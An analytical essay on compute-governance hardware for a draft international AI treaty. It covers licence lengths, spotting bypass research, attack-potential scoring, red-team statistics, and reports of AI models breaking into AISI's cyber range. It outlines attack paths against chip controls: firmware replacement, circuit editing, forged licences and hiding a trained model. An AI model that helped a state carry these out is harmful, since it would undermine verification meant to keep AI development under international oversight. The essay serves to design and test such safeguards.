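Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with alarms that prove little by themselves. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA's basic method is to measure the nuclear material and compare the result with the state's accounts, using seals and cameras as a complement. After a seal breaks, inspectors can measure the material again and may find that it is all there. The IAEA's test of timely detection takes account of the time needed to resolve anomalies, according to a 2017 paper from FDD, a Washington think tank.

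A long gap does more lasting damage because it breaks what inspectors call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what has happened at a site. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and restarted work on enrichment and plutonium production within a few years, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. Outsiders now have to rely on satellite images, seismic data and traces of radioactive gases. The expulsion gave clear warning but did not stop the programme.

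Continuity would be even harder to restore for AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips after a gap, but they couldn't confirm that a chip was unaltered without destroying it. They also couldn't reliably determine what the chips had computed. In ten days, 80,000 H100s could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 28 times the draft treaty's limit. The state could then copy the resulting model to storage drives and hide it, without the shortfall in inventory that removing uranium would leave.

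The most cautious response to such a gap would be to replace every chip. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, replacing 80,000 chips would cost about $2.5 billion. Taking apart a random sample of 300 would cost about $9 million, but it could miss a small number of altered chips and would reveal nothing about a model the state had already trained.

### Licence length

An authority that discovers a violation can refuse to issue the next licence but can't revoke the current one, so a departing state keeps its current licences until they expire.

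That time depends on when the chips renew as well as on how long each licence lasts. Suppose 80,000 chips have 30-day licences, and the state stops cooperating the day after a renewal. If all the chips renew on the same day, the state gets almost a month of full use, and the licence records look normal until the next renewal is due. If renewals are spread evenly over the month, about 2,700 chips are due each day. The other parties notice the first missed renewals within a day, and the state gets the equivalent of only 15 days' use of all 80,000 chips before the last one stops.

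A state with a finished bypass would probably keep renewing its licences until it was ready to use the bypass. Until the last genuine licences expired, other parties could not tell unlocked chips from licensed ones by their power use. They might have to wait 30 days for proof if licences were monthly, but only one day if they were daily.

Short licences are riskier for honest users. If the licensing authority's servers fail for 12 hours and owners renew at the last moment, half of all chips with daily licences will stop, compared with fewer than 2% of those with monthly ones. In a large training run, one stopped chip can interrupt the work of thousands. Owners can renew early, but this protects them only against outages no longer than the licence. Each day added to the licence lets them withstand another day of outage, but it also gives a state that leaves the agreement another day of using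 its chips.

A seven-day licence that chips renew every day would be a reasonable compromise for large sites. A missed renewal would show up within a day, and honest users could keep working through a six-day outage. A departing state would get at most a week of use, which is about 8% of the run in the example. Its chips would stop at about the time the draft treaty's complaint procedure ended. Smaller clusters could have longer licences, because they contribute less to a forbidden run and their owners may have less reliable connections.

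The rules on a chip can expire too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that early versions might last only a month, so that the parties could correct mistakes quickly, and that later versions could last longer. They also warn that a state might agree to stricter rules but secretly sign an extension of the old ones for some of its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring several states to sign each extension would make this harder.

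### Looking for the research

The earliest warning would come from discovering the work on a bypass before the state used it. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for such projects by penetrating other governments' agencies and militaries and investigating possible front companies. They also suggest watching AI researchers for changes in behaviour that could indicate secret work. To detect a bypass project, agencies would instead watch specialists in chip security and failure analysis. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers.

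Larger projects are much more likely to be exposed. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing the project. A project with 300 people would have a 59% chance of exposure within three years (1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰), compared with 6% for a team of 20. The draft agreement would raise these chances by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum and by voiding contracts that forbid them to speak.

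A small team is most likely to be looking for a class break, which needs ideas more than equipment. Preparing a per-chip bypass means buying instruments and training hundreds of technicians, so it should be easier to notice. A class break also takes less time to roll out, so early detection matters more for it even though it is harder to detect.

An agreement could forbid research into defeating the chips' governance mechanisms. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would undermine verification, and proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. But the examples it lists are mostly about training methods and better chips, and do not include attacks on governance hardware. An explicit rule would be better, because without one a state caught running a laboratory to bypass the mechanisms could describe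 the work as ordinary security testing.

A complete ban would be a mistake, because it would also stop the independent testing that designers need. Aarne and Petrie even suggest paying intelligence agencies to try to compromise the production process. The agreement could instead allow this testing only in declared laboratories, with a list of every sample chip and a duty to report flaws to all parties. A government might still keep its best discovery to itself, and auditors would have trouble proving it.

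Requiring owners to hand in failed chips would make undeclared work harder, but a state could pass off the remains of its laboratory samples as ordinary failures, so inspectors would also have to check how the chips failed. The rule wouldn't cover samples that the state had set aside before the agreement or obtained secretly from its own factories. It would work best for new designs made under inspection, because the parties can count every chip from the start.

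## Estimating an attacker's time and cost before deployment

Before relying on a mechanism, the parties could test it in declared laboratories to estimate how long it would withstand an attack. No known public study has measured how long a state would need to defeat a governance mechanism on an AI chip. Governments may have run such tests in secret, but Ansari's review suggests there is little to test yet, because several of the most important mechanisms have no working prototype.

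Some published figures are easily mistaken for survival times. CNAS's 18 months to four years is the time needed to build the mechanisms, and Petrie's one year comes from a calculation about guessing licences, not a test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives no time, but concludes that without a major effort, mechanisms on the chip itself will probably have flaws that nobody can repair. That effort might include replacing millions of chips, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

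For now, estimates have to rely on proxies, such as how long other restricted hardware took to defeat, how laboratories rate attacks on smart cards, and what experts expect.

### Attack-potential ratings

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of computer products. Evaluators give each attack a score, called its attack potential, for the total effort it requires. The EU's rules for smart cards are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The points below come from the February 2025 draft of version 2, but ENISA lists the final text, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies.

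Evaluators score an attack in two parts. Identification means devising the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another device by following the first attacker's instructions. In the table, the first number in each pair is for identification and the second is for exploitation.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour (0/0), under a day (1/3), under a week (2/4), under a month (3/6), over a month (5/8), over four months (6/10) |
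| Expertise | Layman (0/0), proficient (2/2), expert (5/4), experts in several fields (7/6) |
| Knowledge of the target | Public (0/0), restricted (2/2), sensitive (4/3), critical (6/5), known to only a few individuals (9/not practical) |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 (0/0), fewer than 30 (1/2), fewer than 100 (2/4), more than 100 (3/6) |
| Equipment | None (0/0), standard (1/2), specialised (3/4), bespoke (5/6), several bespoke types (7/8) |
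| Special test samples | Public or not needed (0), restricted (2), sensitive (5), critical (9); identification only |

Evaluators add the two parts together. A product whose easiest attack scores 31 or more has High resistance. A score of 25–30 is Moderate, 21–24 is Enhanced-Basic, 16–20 is Basic, and anything lower gets no rating. If any factor is "not practical" for an attacker, the result is automatically High.

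Suppose a laboratory spends a year learning to disable an AI chip's licence check with a circuit-editing machine. After that, an expert with the same kind of machine can unlock another chip in less than a day.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 6 | 3 |
| Expertise | 7 (several fields) | 4 (one expert) |
| Knowledge | 4 (sensitive) | 0 |
| Samples | 2 (fewer than 100) | 0 |
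| Equipment | 5 (bespoke) | 6 (bespoke) |
| Total | 24 | 13 |

The attack scores 37, so the chip has High resistance if no easier attack exists. If the year's work instead produced a master key shared by every chip, the exploitation score would be zero under ENISA's rules, and the total would be 24, which is only Enhanced-Basic. The scheme therefore distinguishes well between a class break and a per-chip bypass.

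The scheme is much less useful for comparing attacks that only a state could carry out. An attack that takes five months gets the same points for time as one that takes two years. Any machine that costs more than €200,000 counts as bespoke, though a government could buy dozens of them. The scheme also treats an attack as impractical if devising it takes more than 2,000 samples, or fewer for products made in small numbers. A state with 80,000 chips could use up 2,000 of them and lose only 2.5% of its stock.

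The score also depends on who the attacker is. An attack that needs critical design information and a critical test sample (such as one with some protections switched off) gets 15 points for the two, almost half of what a High rating requires. A government that can order the chip maker to hand them over can get both with almost no effort. The same chip could therefore deserve a lower rating against the United States than against China.

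Evaluators don't observe the longest times directly. ENISA expects testing of a new smart-card chip to take about three person-months, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it. Evaluators can extrapolate to longer times, but only if measurements or analysis support doing so.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) may be a better model for chips in enclosures. It also scores how long the attacker has access to the device (the "window of opportunity"), which is practically unlimited for a state that owns its chips.

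### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, an American standard for hardware security modules and similar devices, has four levels. For physical security, level 1 requires little more than production-quality parts, and level 2 adds tamper evidence. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure, and the device must erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires the device to detect penetration from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

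The levels specify the defences a device must have, but not how many hours it must withstand an attack, so two devices that pass at level 4 could last very different lengths of time against the same laboratory.

Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest security rating, level 4, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone did break an older IBM device. However, an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that security researchers had been able to break every hardware security module they had got hold of. Both accounts could be roughly right if few researchers have had a level 4 device to attack. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how well these devices would resist a state.

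They suggest a similar certification for FlexHEG's guarantee processor. Certification would rule out badly protected designs, but somebody would still have to estimate how long the well-protected ones could withstand an attack.

### Adding up the steps of an attack

Nuclear security planners use adversary-path analysis to estimate how quickly an intruder could reach a target. They list the routes through a site's fences, walls and doors, add up the delays along each route, and plan for the quickest. They also work out where an alarm would probably go off, because only the delay after the alarm gives guards time to respond.

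The same method works for a chip. The times in this example are invented:

| Path | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the firmware | Open the enclosure (2 months), defeat secure boot (5), write unrestricted firmware (1) | 8 months |
| Alter the circuits | Open the enclosure (2 months), learn to disable the licence check (14) | 16 months |
| Forge licences | Steal the signing keys (10 months) | 10 months |

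The shortest path takes eight months, including two to open the enclosure. If the designers improve the enclosure so that it takes eight months to open, that path takes 14 months, but the state can still forge licences in ten. The improvement adds only two months to the attacker's time, so the designers would do better to spend some of the money on protecting the keys.

A laboratory can sometimes work on several steps at once. If the state can get bare chips before they go into enclosures, one team can work on secure boot while another works on the enclosure, which shortens the first path from eight months to six.

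The time each path would take is also uncertain, which favours an attacker who can try several. If each of three paths has an independent 20% chance of succeeding within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% (1 − 0.8³). The method can't include a path nobody has thought of, which is a bigger problem for a chip with billions of transistors than for a building.

### Red teams, bounties and forecasts

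Unlike the other methods, a red team (specialists whom the defender asks to attack a product) can measure how long a real attack on the actual design takes. CNAS recommended that the US government set up red-teaming and bug bounty programmes for on-chip mechanisms, and suggested starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of existing AI chips.

A bounty can reveal flaws, but an unclaimed one is hard to interpret. If nobody claims a $1 million prize within a year, a thousand skilled people may have tried and failed, or only three people may have tried. Few independent researchers can afford to destroy a $31,000 chip, and someone who finds a flaw might sell it to an intelligence agency for more than the prize. The organisers could lend chips to entrants and ask them to record their hours, which would make a lack of winners much more informative.

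Where no tests exist, the parties can ask experts for estimates. In a structured forecast, each expert privately gives a low, middle and high estimate with reasons. The experts then compare their answers and revise them. Organisers can also ask questions they already know the answers to, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

Even well-placed experts can badly underestimate an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network for models to try to break into. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

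### Thirty team-months without a break

Suppose red teams spend a total of 30 team-months attacking a design and none of them succeeds. In the simplest model, each team finds a break at a constant average rate of λ per month. The probability of seeing no breaks is then e^(−30λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

e^(−30λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/30 ≈ 0.1 breaks per team-month

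At that rate, one team would need ten months on average to find a break. But a state could assign 50 teams to the problem. If they are as good as the test teams and work independently, together they would find 50 × 0.1 = 5 breaks a month. The mean time to the first break would be a fifth of a month, or about six days.

Thirty team-months of failed attacks are too little evidence to rule out the state succeeding in six days. The test would have had the same result if the design could hold for decades.

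To show with the same confidence that *k* teams would need at least *M* months on average, the testers need about 3*kM* team-months without a successful break. For 50 teams and 12 months, that is 1,800 team-months. If each team-month costs $100,000, the test costs $180 million, which is about 7% of the price of 80,000 H100s and which two major powers could afford.

A mean of 12 months is still a weak guarantee, because under this model the state would have a 22% chance of succeeding within the first three months. To show that the design had a 95% chance of lasting the whole year, testers would need about 35,000 team-months, which would cost $3.5 billion, more than the chips themselves.

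### What the calculation assumes

The constant rate is the least realistic assumption, because a difficult attack needs preparation. Suppose every successful attack takes at least four months. Ten teams that work for three months each would then find nothing, however weak the design was. One team working for 30 months would provide better evidence for the same number of team-months. The minimum also helps the defender, because 50 teams would need at least four months to succeed instead of six days.

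The calculation also assumes that the teams work independently. Fifty state teams that have read the same papers will often try the same ideas. If they achieve only as much as ten independent teams would, the time rises from six days to a month. If the test teams also overlap, and their 30 team-months count as only ten because they all overlook the same things, the upper bound triples to 0.3 breaks per team-month and the time falls from six days to two.

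The assumption that state teams are equal to test teams fails if the state knows something the testers don't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intelligence agency already has a secret technique that defeats the design. Public testers who don't know the technique will find nothing whether or not the agency has it, so their failure doesn't lower that 10% chance, even after thousands of team-months.

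State teams may also have far more chips to experiment on than test teams do. Suppose an attack works once in 500 attempts and every failure ruins a chip. A test team with 20 chips would have a 4% chance of success, while a state using 1,000 chips, at a cost of about $31 million, would have an 86% chance. Testers who ran out of chips might reasonably but wrongly report that the attack didn't work.

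Several changes would make a failed test more convincing:

- Give the testers the full design and special samples with some protections turned off. ENISA notes that evaluators can find weak spots much faster this way, and without risking the destruction of the device.
- Secretly plant some flaws in the test chips. If the teams find only six out of ten, they could easily have missed a real one as well.
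- Choose teams from different countries and specialities, so that they are less likely to share blind spots.
- Have the teams report partial successes. A team that got through two of three defences before its time ran out has learned something important, even though it counts as a failure in the formula.
- Run some tests for years and repeat them whenever the design changes.

### Estimates that age

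Even a good estimate applies only to the attackers and tools that existed when it was made. ENISA expects to revise its equipment lists as tools become cheaper and easier to get. Its evaluators also stop counting the work of inventing a technique once it is well established, so a chip's rating can fall even if the chip hasn't changed.

The circuit-editing attack scored 37 in the earlier example. Suppose that ten years later somebody has published the method, and a proficient technician can learn it in less than a week using a few samples and specialised equipment. The attack would then score 7 for identification and 9 for exploitation, a total of 16, which would lower the chip's rating from High to Basic.

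AI tools could make estimates go out of date much faster. AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, had stronger defences than AISI's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models solved it in every completed run, while an older model always failed. The times and costs below are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the number of runs is from Engadget.

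| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, using knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. A team looking for a flaw in a licence check would do similar work.

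The test had important limits. An error in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and one of Windows' main protections was switched off. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were trying to stop them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a British official as saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

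The last two limits matter less for bypassing an AI chip, because nobody defends a chip inside the attacker's own laboratory and a state could use models without safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, which anyone can download and modify, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. Many states could therefore have tools close to the frontier.

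AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two later models did considerably better than the 4.7-month trend. AISI cautions that the trend is not a prediction.

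There is also some direct evidence about finding flaws. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, compared with 22 in earlier tests of Claude Opus. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the effort may have differed, and nobody disclosed how serious the 271 were.

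### Firmware and physical attacks

These results concern company networks and a web browser, so they don't measure how much AI would speed up an attack on a chip's firmware or a physical attack on its circuits. Firmware is software, so some of the improvement probably carries over. But firmware source code is often secret, and an attacker may need the actual chip to test an idea.

AI is likely to speed up physical work less than analysis. It could help plan experiments and interpret images of a chip, but someone still has to prepare samples and run the instruments. Suppose a bypass takes 12 months to develop, nine for analysis and three for laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis five times faster, development takes 4.8 months. Even if the analysis took no time, development would still take three months. Rolling out a per-chip bypass is almost all physical work, so AI might hardly speed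 it up. AI tools are therefore most dangerous where they make a class break easier to find.

Designers can use the same tools before they manufacture a chip, when they can still correct a flaw in its circuits. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts, a thousand runs would cost only $168,000. But those runs can't be treated as a thousand independent teams in the failed-test formula, because copies of one model are likely to overlook the same flaws, and a state might use a newer model that finds them.

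### What an honest estimate would look like

An estimate should name the exact chip design and firmware version, the attacker's resources and access to the chip maker, and the number of chips the attacker needs. It should give the time to develop the attack and the time to roll it out separately, as ranges with a stated probability. A single number, such as "this chip would resist a state for two years", leaves out too much of this information.

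The table shows a possible format for one design. All the figures are invented, and each range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| | State without access to the chip maker | State that controls the chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| Development time | 6–48 months | 0–18 months |
| Chance that the first bypass is a class break | 40% | 80% |
| Rollout of a class break, any number of chips | 1–14 days | 1–14 days |
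| Rollout of a per-chip bypass, 1,000 chips | 1–7 days | 1–7 days |
| Rollout of a per-chip bypass, 80,000 chips | 3–18 months | 3–18 months |

The class break needs its own row because a combined range for 80,000 chips would run from one day to 18 months. Readers might assume the middle of that range was most likely, but in this example rollout would probably take either less than two weeks or more than three months.

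Cost also depends on the number of chips unlocked. Suppose development costs $300 million, working on each chip costs $5,000, 80% of the chips survive, and each ruined chip costs $31,000. Unlocking 1,000 chips would then cost about $314 million, nearly all of it for development. Unlocking 80,000 would cost about $1.4 billion, and ruined chips would be the largest expense.

The parties should also say what each figure is based on, because a range from a two-year red-team test deserves more trust than the same range from five experts' guesses. If they use the estimate to decide how often to inspect, they should plan for the short end of the range. They may then inspect more often than necessary, but that is better than risking the loss of most of their warning time if an attack is faster than they planned for.

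Every estimate should have an expiry date. Engadget reported that, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A new estimate every six months would be reasonable for a mechanism that depends on firmware. An estimate for a bypass that requires physical work on every chip could probably last a year or two, unless somebody published a faster method.
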